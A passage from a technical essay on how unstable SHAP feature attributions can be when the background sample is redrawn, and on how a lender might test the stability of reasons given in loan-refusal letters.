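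On Give Me Some Credit, even the top-ranked feature often changed between runs. About a third of the borrowers had the same leading feature in all five runs. Among the other 67.7%, an average of 63% of pairs of runs disagreed (42.9 divided by 67.7). If a borrower has only two different leading features across five runs, at most six of the ten pairs can disagree, which happens when the runs split three to two. An average above 60% therefore means that some borrowers had at least three different leading features.

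Hardly any of this is visible by Euclidean distance. The share of pairs above the corresponding threshold rounds to 0% for every dataset and model. On Give Me Some Credit, attributions computed with 100 random cases differed from those computed with the full training set by an average of only 0.006 to 0.010, depending on the model. A lender who monitored only Euclidean distance would conclude that the explanations were stable.

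With random backgrounds, the FT-Transformer had the highest top-3 disagreement rates of the five models, so the table is closer to a bad case than a typical one. Explanations for neural networks often varied more than those for trees, though not on every dataset. On German Credit, instability rose with the number of reasons. Averaged over four ways of choosing the background, two runs disagreed on the top two features in 14% of comparisons and on the top five in 46%, so a letter with five reasons would be much harder to reproduce than one with two. But on Give Me Some Credit with random backgrounds, the top two differed in 53% of comparisons, slightly more often than the top three.

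### Which results isolate the background

For German Credit, the budget of 1,024 covers only a small fraction of the coalitions, so the 8.1% and the 28% include noise from both the background and the choice of coalitions. For the other three datasets, the budget covers every coalition, so differences between runs come from the background. The 67.7% is therefore better evidence about background redraws than any German Credit result, even though the worst single example, applicant 187, is from German Credit.

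Runs with the full training set as the background, where only coalition sampling can cause disagreement, confirm the difference. Disagreement fell to roughly zero on Diabetes, but on German Credit the neural networks still produced different top-3 sets in about 9% to 13% of comparisons.

The mixture is probably worst in a further experiment on Arrhythmia, a medical dataset with 278 features. Hwang and colleagues again used 1,024 coalitions and 100 background cases, and limited each explanation to ten features. The five runs disagreed on the leading feature for more than half of the 84 patients. About four in five pairs of runs had different top-3 sets, the worst top-3 result in the study. Two explanations of the same patient shared about five of their ten features. These results don't show how much of the disagreement a larger background would remove.

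### Larger and better-chosen backgrounds

With 1,600 background cases instead of 100, top-3 exceedance for the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit fell from 49% to 19%, so a lender using sixteen times the usual computation would still get different top threes in nearly one pair of runs in five. By the square-root rule, the errors should have been a quarter as large, but disagreement fell only by a factor of 2.6, as one would expect if many borrowers have nearly tied features. In the ranking example of the previous section, the same increase in $K$ nearly eliminated disagreement for the wider gap, but not for the narrow one. In some of the other experiments, a moderately larger background brought no improvement.

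Choosing the cases carefully helped less. Hwang and colleagues tested Compress Then Explain, Baniecki and colleagues' method for selecting a background that resembles the full data. On Give Me Some Credit, it reduced disagreement between two runs about the leading feature from 42.9% to 32.0%. But the share of borrowers for whom the five runs did not all agree fell only from 67.7% to 62.0%. On the two small datasets, this kind of disagreement was slightly more common than with random backgrounds, by four applicants and three patients, which could easily be chance.

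Another method tested draws 20 cases from each fifth of the model's predicted scores, so that the background always covers the whole range of risk. With this method, random sampling and Compress Then Explain taken together, top-3 exceedance on Give Me Some Credit ranged from 10% to 65% across the five models. Summarising the data by clusters made the runs agree far more, but the attributions often moved away from those obtained with the full training set.

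Conditional Shapley values were slightly more stable than ordinary ones. They replace missing features with values that fit the known features, instead of treating features as independent. On the Diabetes dataset with the FT-Transformer, repeated estimates disagreed on the leading feature for 10.1% of patients, compared with 13.9% for ordinary Shapley values. With the multilayer perceptron, the figures were 12.7% and 16.5%. The remaining variation came from the method's random simulations, not from redrawing a background sample.

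### Confident predictions

Unstable explanations occur even far from the decision threshold, not just near it, where a lender might call in a person anyway. Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions, with a probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, with uncertain ones between 0.4 and 0.6. Explanations of uncertain predictions generally varied more, but confident predictions also had unstable rankings. For several of the models on Give Me Some Credit, explanations of confident predictions were less stable than those of uncertain ones.

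A likely reason is that confident predictions can have very small attributions. Only 6.7% of the borrowers in that dataset had serious payment difficulties. If the model gives a borrower a 3% risk and the background average is 7%, the ten attributions must sum to −0.04. Unless large positive and negative attributions cancel out, each is only a few thousandths, and an error of that size can reorder them. Hwang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but did not test whether the rarity of defaults was the cause.

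The 67.7% covers all 9,000 borrowers, most of whom a lender would accept and so wouldn't send reasons for refusal. When an applicant's risk is 90%, there is much more to explain, so the leading features may be further apart. The rate among refusals could well be lower, but applicant 187, with a score of 0.94, shows that a confident refusal can still have very unstable reasons.

### Redraws in medicine

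In *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how the size of the background sample affects explanations, using intensive-care records. They trained a neural network to predict death in hospital from 21 measurements such as age, blood pressure and platelet count. They drew 100 background samples at each of several sizes, from 100 to 1,000 cases, and used every sample to explain the model's predictions for the same 13,476 admissions. They used DeepExplainer, a SHAP method for neural networks that doesn't sample coalitions of features, so only the background varied.

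The variance of the attributions, summed over patients and measurements, fell by a factor of nearly 13 when the background sample grew from 100 to 1,000 cases. This is reasonably close to the factor of 10 that the square-root rule predicts. For individual measurements, the factor ranged from about 5 for heart rate to about 23 for sodium.

Yuan and colleagues also ranked the measurements by total absolute attribution over all patients, divided each ranking into quarters, and compared the quarters between redraws. The average Jaccard similarity (1 minus the distance) rose from 0.868 with 100 cases to 0.924 with 1,000. A stricter score, based on whether neighbouring measurements kept their order, rose from 0.432 to 0.644. The quarters were therefore much more reliable than the exact order.

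The middle of the ranking was least stable. With 100 cases, the similarities from the top quarter to the bottom were 0.903, 0.787, 0.832 and 0.950. Some of this pattern comes from the measure itself, because the top quarter can exchange members only with the second, while the second can exchange them with both the first and the third. The top quarter's distance (one minus similarity) of 0.097 is therefore also part of the second quarter's 0.213, which leaves roughly 0.116 for exchanges with the third. By this estimate, the boundary in the middle of the ranking was only slightly less stable than the one below the top five measurements.

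More recent medical studies look at the features that a clinician or patient would see. Boulanger (2026), in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, describes an alert system for cardiac intensive care that passes the top five of 86 features to a language model, which writes a short note for the physician. Boulanger redrew the background ten times at each of five sizes. The Jaccard similarity of the top-five sets averaged 0.776 with 25 background cases and 0.869 with 100. The second figure would result if one feature changed in about four out of ten pairs of redraws. The explanations came from a tree method that needs no coalition sampling, so the differences again mostly reflect the background. But the note names only two features, and Boulanger did not measure how stable the top two were.

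Similarity rose by only 0.013 at 200 background cases and fell back at 500, which Boulanger takes as support for using 100. But by default, the tree explainer randomly samples 100 rows from any larger background. Unless Boulanger overrode that default, the runs with 200 and 500 cases also used only 100, which may explain why similarity changed so little.

Agreement was much poorer in a study of the risk of arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer. In *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues (2026) explained a fixed model's predictions for 3,670 patients five times, each time with a new background of 30 cases. The sets of top-ten features had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.433, so two runs shared about six of their ten features. The rank correlation over all 79 features was 0.592.

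Umbrico and colleagues attribute the poor agreement to the background, but each run also used only 300 coalitions. With 79 features, it takes 158 coalitions to cover those with exactly one feature present or one absent, so Kernel SHAP had to select the rest from an enormous number of possibilities. Whatever the cause, a patient who received one of these explanations would have good reason to distrust it, but the study can't separate the effect of the background from that of using so few coalitions.

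The choice of test matters when comparing methods. Umbrico and colleagues also ran LIME five times, and with a top-ten similarity of 0.671 it looked clearly more stable than SHAP. Conti and colleagues found SHAP more stable in most of their cases, but they had kept the background fixed, which removes the main source of variation in SHAP when the software evaluates every coalition. The two studies also used different data and sampling budgets, so the background may not account for the whole difference in results.

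In time-series data, the features are values at particular moments, and there can be very many. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) reports a test of six methods with ten backgrounds and one case from each of four datasets. Kernel SHAP was the most sensitive to the choice of background. A method that attributes the output to groups of related variables over stretches of time was consistently more stable. Four cases are too few to estimate how often explanations change, and the measure, cosine similarity, compares the overall pattern of attributions, so it can miss a change in which feature ranks first. But the result is plausible, since a group's total attribution can stay steady while the attributions of its members shift.

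### Why overall rankings look more stable

Researchers often report a global ranking based on the average absolute attribution over many cases. These rankings can be very stable even when individual explanations are not. In the linear model from the previous section, a shift of 1.2 months in the background mean could reverse the sign of the attribution for an applicant close to the average. Across the whole population, the same shift raises some absolute attributions and lowers others, so the average absolute attribution changes by only about half a percent if loan durations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 12 months.

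*Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a typical study, compares Kernel SHAP backgrounds of 50, 100, 150 and 200 cases for models of concrete made from slag, using ten train-test splits. The global rankings agreed closely at all four sizes, which is good enough for deciding which ingredients matter in general. A lender could not use a global result like this to show that the reasons given to one applicant were stable.

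### Retraining is a different test

Many studies of explanation stability change the model as well. Xiang and colleagues, who developed RoSHAP, draw a new training set from the data with replacement, fit a new model, and compute SHAP values for the cases left out. They repeat this many times and add up each feature's absolute attributions within each repetition. The score of feature $j$ is

$$\mathrm{RoSHAP}_j=(1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

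where $P_{0j}$ is the share of repetitions in which the feature's total is zero, $m_j$ is the median of the other totals, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation. Two features that are active in every repetition and have a median total of 10 would score 50 if the standard deviation is 2, but only 20 if it is 5.

Repeating the analysis works well for finding features that carry real signal. In a simulation with 600 cases and 1,000 features, ten of them informative, 1,000 repetitions ranked eight of the ten in the top 12. A single model's SHAP values ranked four there and gave zero to the feature with the strongest signal. On real genetic data, three models each classified every test case correctly, but their top three genes differed substantially.

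A low RoSHAP score doesn't mean that an explanation of the lender's current model is wrong, since the refitted models may work differently from it. Refitting tests whether a feature matters across the models the data could have produced, while redrawing the background tests whether the software correctly computed the reasons for the model that made the decision.

Hwang and colleagues measured both effects on the same cases by varying the training seed with the explanation settings fixed, then doing the reverse. On German Credit and Diabetes, retraining generally changed the explanations more, with some exceptions among the models. On ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit, redrawing the background changed them more. This makes sense because a few hundred training cases allow quite different models, while 36,000 constrain the model much more. A background of 100 is equally small for both. A large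 lender would therefore probably gain more from a better background than from a more stable training procedure.

Retraining can reorder many features even without new data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes 50 models trained on the same cases with different random seeds and explained on the same test set. The order of 102 feature pairs, or 23%, was unstable. When each model also had its own train-test split, the number rose to 162, or 37%.

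Some studies change both the model and the background at once. *Explainable deep learning for healthcare workforce attrition* uses synthetic data on hospital staff. Each of its 20 runs had a new background of 200 cases and a partly retrained network. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.94, and all runs produced the same seven main drivers of resignations. This agreement means that neither change can have had much effect on the overall rankings. But these are again averages over the whole workforce, and the reasons for predicting that a particular nurse will resign could be far less stable.

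## How could a stability threshold be chosen?

A stability requirement needs a pass mark, which is the amount of disagreement between runs at which an explanation fails. A lender could set it using a comparison with random rankings, a limit on how often the test may approve a wrong ranking, or the costs of wrong reasons and of reviews. Any pass mark depends on how the lender runs the test, so the rule has to specify the test procedure first.

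### What the rule has to specify

The rule needs a measure of disagreement and a depth $k$. The top-$k$ Jaccard distance, with $k$ equal to the number of reasons in the letter, doesn't specify which features to rank. Hwang and colleagues rank features by absolute attribution, so the top three can include a feature that lowered the applicant's risk, which can't be a reason for refusal. A lender would do better to rank only the features that raised the risk.

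The size of the background sample, $K$, matters as much. On Give Me Some Credit, a background of 1,600 cases instead of 100 cut top-3 disagreement by more than half, which makes the same pass mark much easier to meet. Using a larger background is a legitimate way to pass, because it makes the attributions more accurate. But a regulator who sets a pass mark without setting $K$ leaves the strictness of the rule undecided. The lender should also test the same explanation that it puts in the letter. If it tests single runs of 100 cases and then prints the mean of five runs, the applicant receives a more precise explanation than the one tested.

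The number of runs can also change how strict a threshold is. In the earlier ranking example, five runs all agree on the order of the two features about 30% of the time, but ten runs all agree only 9% of the time. A rule that requires every run to agree therefore gets harder to pass with each extra run, while a rule based on the share of disagreeing pairs does not.

Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, derive a minimum number of runs from coin-toss probabilities. They explain many slightly altered copies of an input, without redrawing the background, and count how often a feature scores above a cut-off. A feature that exceeds the cut-off only half the time would do so in four runs out of four in 6.3% of tests, and in five out of five in 3.1%, so significance at the 5% level requires at least five runs. Gan and colleagues use ten because too few features reached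 significance with five. With ten runs, a feature is significant if it exceeds the cut-off in at least nine.

### Comparison with random rankings

A Jaccard distance of 0.4 is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Hwang and colleagues compare the distances between real explanations with those between randomly generated ones. For rankings they use the Mallows model, which starts from a central ranking $\pi_0$ and shuffles it. The probability of a ranking $\pi$ is

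$$P(\pi)=\frac{q^{\,m(\pi,\pi_0)}}{Z}$$

where $m$ is the number of feature pairs that $\pi$ puts in the opposite order from $\pi_0$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The parameter $q$, between 0 and 1, controls the amount of shuffling, because each additional reversed pair multiplies the probability by $q$. With three features and $q=0.4$, the central ranking has a probability of 46%, each of the two rankings with one reversed pair 18%, each of the two with two reversed pairs 7%, and the complete reversal 3%.

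Hwang and colleagues draw 20,000 pairs of rankings around the same centre for each of $q=0.3$, 0.4 and 0.5. They compute the mean distance at each value and use the lowest mean as the threshold, which is 0.298 for the top three of German Credit's 16 features.

This threshold is given to three decimal places, but any threshold from 0 up to just below 0.5 has the same effect, because a single changed feature already gives a distance of 0.5. A lender who uses this measure is choosing how many of the three reasons may change, and the Mallows model doesn't help with that choice.

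Two runs can also exceed the threshold while disagreeing less often than random rankings would. At $q=0.3$, the mildest setting, the formula implies that two random rankings have different top-3 sets about 57% of the time, compared with 49% for Give Me Some Credit with 100 background cases. Being below 57% doesn't make 49% acceptable, because the random rankings behind the threshold are themselves too unstable to serve as a standard for refusal letters.

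The choice of $q$ is also circular. Hwang and colleagues centred the range on 0.4 because it roughly matched the variability they observed. That is reasonable for comparing the instability of datasets, but a legal standard set this way would become more lenient if explanations in general became noisier.

For the Euclidean distance between attributions, they use a Dirichlet model, which divides a fixed total $T$ at random among the $d$ features and gives a group of $r$ leading features a share $\rho$ of it on average. The expected squared distance between two such random explanations is

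$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert X-Y\rVert^2=\frac{2T^2\,\bigl(1-\sum_i a_i^2\bigr)}{\kappa+1}$$

where $a_i$ is the average share of feature $i$, namely $\rho/r$ for each leading feature and $(1-\rho)/(d-r)$ for each of the others. A larger $\kappa$ makes the random explanations more alike. They set $T=0.4$, the average in their datasets, let a third of the features lead, and vary $\rho$ from 0.6 to 0.8 and $\kappa$ from 5 to 15. The threshold is the smallest square root of this expectation.

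With the ten features of Give Me Some Credit, the threshold is 0.125, which explains why hardly any pair of runs exceeded it. If a borrower's attributions are all negative or zero and sum to −0.04, two explanations can be at most 0.057 apart, even if they have no features in common, so the borrower can never fail the test. A threshold meant to detect changes in the reasons can't depend on a fixed total like this.

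Hwang and colleagues don't present either threshold as a test, and they say the ranges are not confidence intervals or tests with a set false-positive rate. Their formal definition of instability also requires a minimum share of pairs to exceed the threshold, but they don't choose a share or use one to classify individual cases.

### Applicant 187 and the stable core

They suggest two summaries for individual cases. One is a score, $C$, which is the probability that five random rankings from a Mallows model disagree with one another, on average, at least as much as the five runs do. The median applicant in German Credit has a $C$ of 0.68. Applicant 187 has a $C$ of 0.002, so only one random set in 500 would disagree at least as much as that applicant's runs.

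The other summary is the stable core, the features in the top three in at least four of five runs. The full figures for applicant 187 show how the core comes to be empty:

| Feature | Runs with the feature in the top three | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | 3 of 5 | 1–4 |
| Checking account | 3 of 5 | 1–5 |
| Loan amount | 3 of 5 | 1–6 |
| Credit history | 3 of 5 | 3–11 |
| Loan duration | 2 of 5 | 2–5 |
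| Existing credits | 1 of 5 | 2–11 |

The result depends heavily on the cut-off. If three runs out of five were enough, applicant 187 would have four stable reasons instead of none, although a top-three list has room for only three. Hwang and colleagues offer the four-of-five rule only as an illustration. They also say that $C$ is not a probability that the explanation is correct, and that its value depends on the number of features, the number of runs and the amount of shuffling in the model.

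$C$ is still useful for finding the worst cases. A lender that sent everyone with a $C$ below 0.01 to a reviewer would catch applicant 187. But a high $C$ shows only that the runs were no more disordered than shuffled rankings usually are, which is too weak a basis for telling someone why they can't have a loan.

### Limiting the rate of wrong rankings

A more direct standard is the probability that the stated ranking is wrong. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) provides tests for whether the highest-ranked features in an explanation also have the highest target attributions. The user chooses an error rate $\alpha$, such as 5%, and the tests are meant to accept a wrong ranking no more often than that.

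Their test for the leading feature compares it with every feature below it. If the runner-up is the hardest to rule out, the test reduces to a familiar one. The leader passes if

$$\frac{\hat\phi_1-\hat\phi_2}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_2^2}}\ \ge\ z_{1-\alpha/2}$$

where $\hat\phi_1$ and $\hat\phi_2$ are the two estimated attributions, $\mathrm{SE}_1$ and $\mathrm{SE}_2$ are their standard errors, and $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for an $\alpha$ of 5%. The test uses $\alpha/2$ because the data also determined which feature to call the leader. The leader must beat every other feature, so the least convincing comparison decides the result. For this reason there is no need to correct for the number of comparisons, which would make the test much weaker.

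To verify the order of the top features, the procedure tests the first feature against all those below it, then the second against all those below it, and stops at the first failure. It returns the number of places it could verify, which may be zero. For the top-$k$ set, the user fixes $k$ in advance, and the procedure tests each member against each non-member. The order within the set doesn't matter, so close features cause difficulty only when they are on opposite sides of the set's boundary. This version suits a letter that lists three reasons without ranking them.

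In the ranking example, an estimated gap equal to the true one becomes significant with about 600 background cases if $\alpha$ is 5%, about 420 if it is 10%, and about 260 if it is 20%. But the estimated gap falls below the true one half the time, so at 5% a lender with 600 cases would have only an even chance of verifying the order. A 90% chance requires about 1,640 cases.

The tests assume that the estimates for different features are independent, which is doubtful when they come from the same background cases. In the two-feature credit model, the difference between the two attributions had a standard deviation of 0.39, but the formula for independent attributions gives 0.34. If the two features were exactly tied, a test using 0.34 and a nominal error rate of 5% would wrongly rank one above the other about 9% of the time.

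For two features, the lender can avoid this by computing the difference for each reference case and using the standard deviation of those differences. This is harder with more features, because Goldwasser and Hooker found that a test that allows for correlations needs an assumption at least as questionable as independence. The error rates they measured for Kernel SHAP, where the estimates share data, stayed within the limit.

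*Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (2025) notes that if features on the boundary have exactly the same value, the top-$k$ set is not unique, so no amount of sampling can identify it. *SHAP@k* (2023) avoids this problem by allowing the answer to include a feature from outside the true top $k$ if its value is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the $k$-th highest. With a gap of only 0.002, establishing the exact order would take about 9,600 background cases even if the estimate were exactly right, while establishing that the lower feature is not ahead by more than 0.01 would take about 270.

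Goldwasser and Hooker criticise this approach because it can approve features that don't belong in the top $k$. For a refusal letter, that seems acceptable. An applicant loses little if the third reason is a feature that contributed 0.048 to the risk instead of one that contributed 0.050, and without a tolerance the rule would hold back decisions over differences too small to matter.

### Why repeated looks need another test

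If a lender starts with a small background, tests the ranking, and adds more cases whenever the ranking fails, the error rate of an ordinary test rises, because each repeat is another opportunity for a chance result. If two features are exactly tied and the lender tests at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, the chance of wrongly finding a difference at least once is about 19%.

SPRT-SHAP, one of Goldwasser and Hooker's two algorithms, combines Kernel SHAP with a sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald introduced in 1945. After each batch, it computes how many times more likely the data are if the higher-ranked feature is truly ahead than if it is not. It accepts the ranking once this ratio reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$ for every comparison, where $\beta$ is the allowed rate of missed findings. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.2$, the ratio must reach 16. For a leader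 and its runner-up, this means a gap of about 2.6 standard errors instead of 1.96. In the ranking example, the background would need about 1,080 cases instead of 600.

In practice the algorithm never concludes that two features are tied, because the ratio would have to fall to 0.21 and the algorithm computes it in a way that keeps it at 1 or above. It therefore returns only "verified" or "failed to verify". A failure may mean that the features are practically equal or that the lender stopped too early.

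The argument that SPRT-SHAP remains valid however long it runs also seems to have a gap. Wald's guarantee applies to two hypotheses fixed in advance, but SPRT-SHAP adjusts one of them to fit the data at each look. If two features were exactly tied and sampling never stopped, chance fluctuations would eventually push the ratio past any fixed threshold. Goldwasser and Hooker tested every 1,000 samples up to a maximum of 50,000, which allows at most 50 looks and so limits this risk.

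Confidence sequences avoid this problem. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which concerns tests of causal claims about the inner workings of neural networks, uses intervals that contain the true value at every sample size simultaneously, with probability $1-\delta$. For an average of $n$ values between 0 and 1, a simple version extends

$$b_n=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}},\qquad \delta_n=\frac{6\delta}{\pi^2n^2}$$

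on either side of the estimate. The allowances $\delta_n$ for all sample sizes add up to $\delta$, so the user can stop at any time. The price is high because the formula uses only the range of the values and not their actual spread. Applied to the gap of 0.008 in a model whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, it would need about a million background cases. Versions that use the measured variance need far fewer.

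StableSHAP, Goldwasser and Hooker's other algorithm, estimates each feature separately by sampling random orderings. If it can't separate features $i$ and $j$, it discards the samples for both and draws new ones. The size of the new sample is roughly

$$n'=\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}^2\,(s_i^2+s_j^2)}{(\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j)^2}$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the standard deviations of individual samples. A gap half as large therefore leads to a sample four times as large. The algorithm concentrates on the features whose order is in doubt. For one person in a census dataset, marital status led so clearly that it never needed more than the initial 100 samples.

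Discarding the old data makes each attempt independent of the last, but repeated attempts still raise the chance of a false verdict. If two features were tied, ten independent tests at 5% would produce at least one false verdict about them 40% of the time. The limit of 10,000 samples per feature helps because a very small estimated gap makes the next sample so large that the algorithm soon reaches the limit.

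### Error rates and failures in the experiments

Goldwasser and Hooker tested their methods on neural networks trained on five datasets, including German Credit. They explained 30 cases per dataset 50 times each and counted how often an approved ranking differed from the most common one. When they applied the tests to finished explanations, the error rate for any case was at most 4% with an $\alpha$ of 5% and at most 12% with an $\alpha$ of 20%.

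The sampling algorithms also stayed within the limit wherever they returned a result. StableSHAP came closest to the limit, with error rates of up to 10% at an $\alpha$ of 10% and up to 20% at an $\alpha$ of 20%. SPRT-SHAP had an error rate of zero at the 10% level and at most 8% at the 20% level. But at the 10% level it could not determine the order of the top five features reasonably often on any of the five datasets. It could determine which features were in the top five on all of them, which is another reason for a lender to test the set rather than the order.

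These error rates describe the easier cases. For the sampling algorithms, Goldwasser and Hooker counted only cases in which at least 90% of the repetitions ended in a verdict, which excluded many cases with close features. The error rates also don't isolate the effect of redrawing the background. The software filled in the missing features with ten random draws for each coalition, so the errors combine noise from the choice of coalitions with noise from the filled-in values.

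In more than a quarter of the finished explanations for German Credit cases, the test could not verify even the leading feature at the 5% level, although each explanation used about 2,100 sampled coalitions. The median number of verified places was one, rising to two when $\alpha$ was 20%. If a lender had to verify three reasons in order with this amount of computation, at least half of these cases would fail.

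### Weighing the costs

Neither approach determines how small $\alpha$ should be. That depends on what a wrong reason costs and what the lender would do instead. Pattern recognition has a standard rule for such choices, which comes from Chow's paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). It concerns a classifier that may decline to classify a case, at a fixed cost. Soen (2025), in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, states it for any kind of loss. The aim is to minimise

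$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(1-r(x))\,\ell(x)+r(x)\,c\bigr]$$

where $r(x)$ is 1 if the system declines case $x$ and 0 otherwise, $\ell(x)$ is the loss from deciding, and $c$ is the cost of declining. Each case adds its own term to the total, so one can minimise the terms separately. The system should decline a case when its expected loss is at least $c$.

In Chow's setting, the loss comes from a wrong label. To apply the rule to explanations, let $p$ be the probability that the letter states a wrong reason, $L$ the cost of a wrong reason, and $c$ the cost of a review. Issuing the letter has an expected cost of $pL$ and withholding the decision costs $c$, so the lender should withhold if

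$$pL>c,\qquad\text{that is, if}\quad p>\frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose a review costs 30 dollars and a wrong reason does 300 dollars' worth of harm, perhaps because the applicant spends months fixing the wrong thing. The threshold is 30/300, or 10%. Suppose also that the letter gives only the higher-ranked of the two features in the ranking example. If the ranking comes from a single run with 100 background cases, the chance of giving the wrong feature is 21%. The expected cost is 63 dollars, so the lender should withhold the decision. If the ranking comes from the mean of five such runs, the chance falls to 4% and the expected cost to about 11 dollars, so the lender should issue the decision.

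A third option is to use more computation, which is usually cheap. With 1,600 background cases, the expected cost of a wrong reason falls to about 20 cents. At the speed estimated earlier, the explanation would take about two and a half minutes to compute and cost roughly eight cents if a graphics processor costs two dollars an hour. A lender should therefore try a larger background before comparing the costs of issuing and withholding.

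The reviewer may also give wrong reasons. If this happens with probability $h$, the expected cost of withholding the decision is $c+hL$, and the condition for withholding becomes $(p-h)L>c$. If $h$ is 5%, the threshold in the example rises from 10% to 15%. If reviewers are no more reliable than the explanation, withholding the decision adds cost without improving the reasons.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, point out that costs like these are hard to set when they come in different units. A reviewer's time has a price, but a misleading reason may cost the applicant a year of unnecessary saving. They prove that two other ways of stating the goal lead to the same kind of threshold: limiting the average loss among the accepted cases, or requiring a minimum share of cases to be accepted. An invented set of refusals shows the connection:

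| Share of refusals | Probability of a wrong reason | Expected cost of issuing |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1% | $3 |
| 15% | 5% | $15 |
| 10% | 20% | $60 |
| 5% | 40% | $120 |

With a review cost of 30 dollars, the lender issues the refusals in the top two rows, which make up 85% of the total. About 1.7% of those letters contain a wrong reason, compared with 5.5% if the lender issued them all. The result would be the same if a regulator allowed wrong reasons in at most 1.7% of issued letters, or if the lender's staff could review only 15% of refusals, and neither limit requires putting a price on anything. The limit on reviews is similar to one of the ways Stradiotti and colleagues suggest setting their threshold. The 1.7% limit applies to the average, so the lender still issues some letters with a 5% chance of a wrong reason.

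A lender could also use the cost ratio of 10% as the $\alpha$ in Goldwasser and Hooker's tests, but $\alpha$ limits wrong rankings that pass as a share of all tests, rather than as a share of the rankings that pass. If only half of the explanations pass, an error rate of 10% could mean that as many as 20% of the passing rankings are wrong.

### How noisy a five-run check is

The lender has to estimate $p$ to use the cost rule. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. With five runs, the errors in this estimate are large. The share of runs in which a feature appears in the top three can only be a multiple of 20%, and a result of three out of five, like that for applicant 187's savings, has a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 95%.

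The four-of-five rule shows the consequences. If a feature truly belongs to the top three in 90% of runs, the probability that it appears in at least four of five is

$$5(0.9)^4(0.1)+(0.9)^5\approx 0.92$$

If three such features are independent, they all pass only 77.5% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other features and for a rule that requires the same proportion, 16 out of 20.

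| True share of runs in the top three | Passes four of five | Three such features all pass four of five | Passes 16 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 93% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 92% | 77.5% | 96% |
| 80% | 74% | 40% | 63% |
| 60% | 34% | 4% | 5% |
| 50% | 19% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The five-run rule therefore errs in both directions. It rejects a fairly stable set of three reasons more than one time in five, and almost one time in five it accepts a feature that appears in the top three in only half of runs. Twenty runs separate these two cases much better, although features close to the 80% cut-off remain uncertain.

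Independence is only an approximation, because a feature can enter the top three only by displacing another. The three 90% features all pass 76% of the time if at most one of them drops out in any run, and 92% of the time if they always drop out together. The first pattern seems more likely when the fourth-ranked feature is the only one close to the top three.

A lender could also exploit a noisy test by repeating it and keeping the best result. Three features with true shares of 80% have a 40% chance of passing together in one run, but a 78% chance of doing so at least once in three runs. The rule would have to fix the number of runs and the random seeds in advance, or require the lender to record every attempt.

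Counting how often a feature appears in the top three discards most of the information. Five runs with 100 background cases each contain 500 single-reference attributions for every feature, and the count reduces them to five yes-or-no answers. If the lender keeps the individual attributions, it can use all 500 to estimate the gap between the third and fourth features and its standard error, without computing more model outputs. The lender can then see whether the gap is small and calculate how many more cases it would need to settle the order.

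## What does a stable explanation leave unchecked?

When five runs give a refused applicant the same three reasons, the lender knows that the draw of the background sample made little difference. But the reasons could still be the same in every run if the sample came from the wrong population, if the runs were centred on something other than the target attribution, or if the target attribution misrepresented what the model does.

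### Two populations, two stable answers

Redrawing the background sample changes its cases but not the reference distribution they come from. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026) traces most of the difficulties in computing SHAP values to the choice of this distribution and the choice of how many coalitions to use. It notes that users of the SHAP library make both choices, even if only implicitly.

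An example from Merrick and Taly shows how much the first decision can matter. They trained a five-feature model on data from Lending Club, an online lender, to predict whether a borrower will default. They assumed the lender accepts 15% of applications, and explained why the model refused a borrower with a high income and a predicted risk of 0.28. They compared this borrower first with all applicants and then with accepted applicants only.

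| Feature | Attribution against all applicants | Attribution against accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt relative to income | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Average predicted risk of the reference cases | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The 95% intervals extend at most 0.0007 on either side of these attributions. Even allowing for rounding, the two values for the credit score are at least 0.01 apart, more than ten times that margin. Redraws would keep giving the credit score about 0.00 when the background comes from all applicants and about 0.02 when it comes from accepted applicants. Someone who saw only the first column would conclude that credit score, income and debt played no part in the refusal, although they account for about a third of the total in the second column.

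The columns differ because the model would refuse about 85% of all applicants. An attribution is an average over the reference cases, so the 0.00 for the credit score combines 0.02 when compared with the accepted 15% and roughly zero when compared with the refused 85%. It is true that the borrower's credit score did about as much harm as a typical refused applicant's, but this doesn't explain the refusal.

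A plainly unsuitable reference distribution can also give tight intervals. In another example, Merrick and Taly explained why a model gave one person in a census dataset a low probability of earning more than 50,000 dollars. When they drew every feature of the reference cases uniformly from its range, capital gains received an attribution of −0.79, more than the whole difference to be explained. Like over 90% of the people in the data, this person had no capital gains. A uniform draw almost never gives exactly zero, so nearly all the artificial reference cases had capital gains. No interval in the comparison extended more than 0.012 on either side of its estimate.

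### Choosing the population by the question

Merrick and Taly argue that the reference distribution should depend on the question being asked. They draw on psychological research according to which people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. If grading software gives an essay a B+, they suggest comparing it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all essays. By the same logic, an explanation for a refused borrower should compare them with accepted applicants. A risk manager asking why an application scores above average would have good reason to compare it with all applicants.

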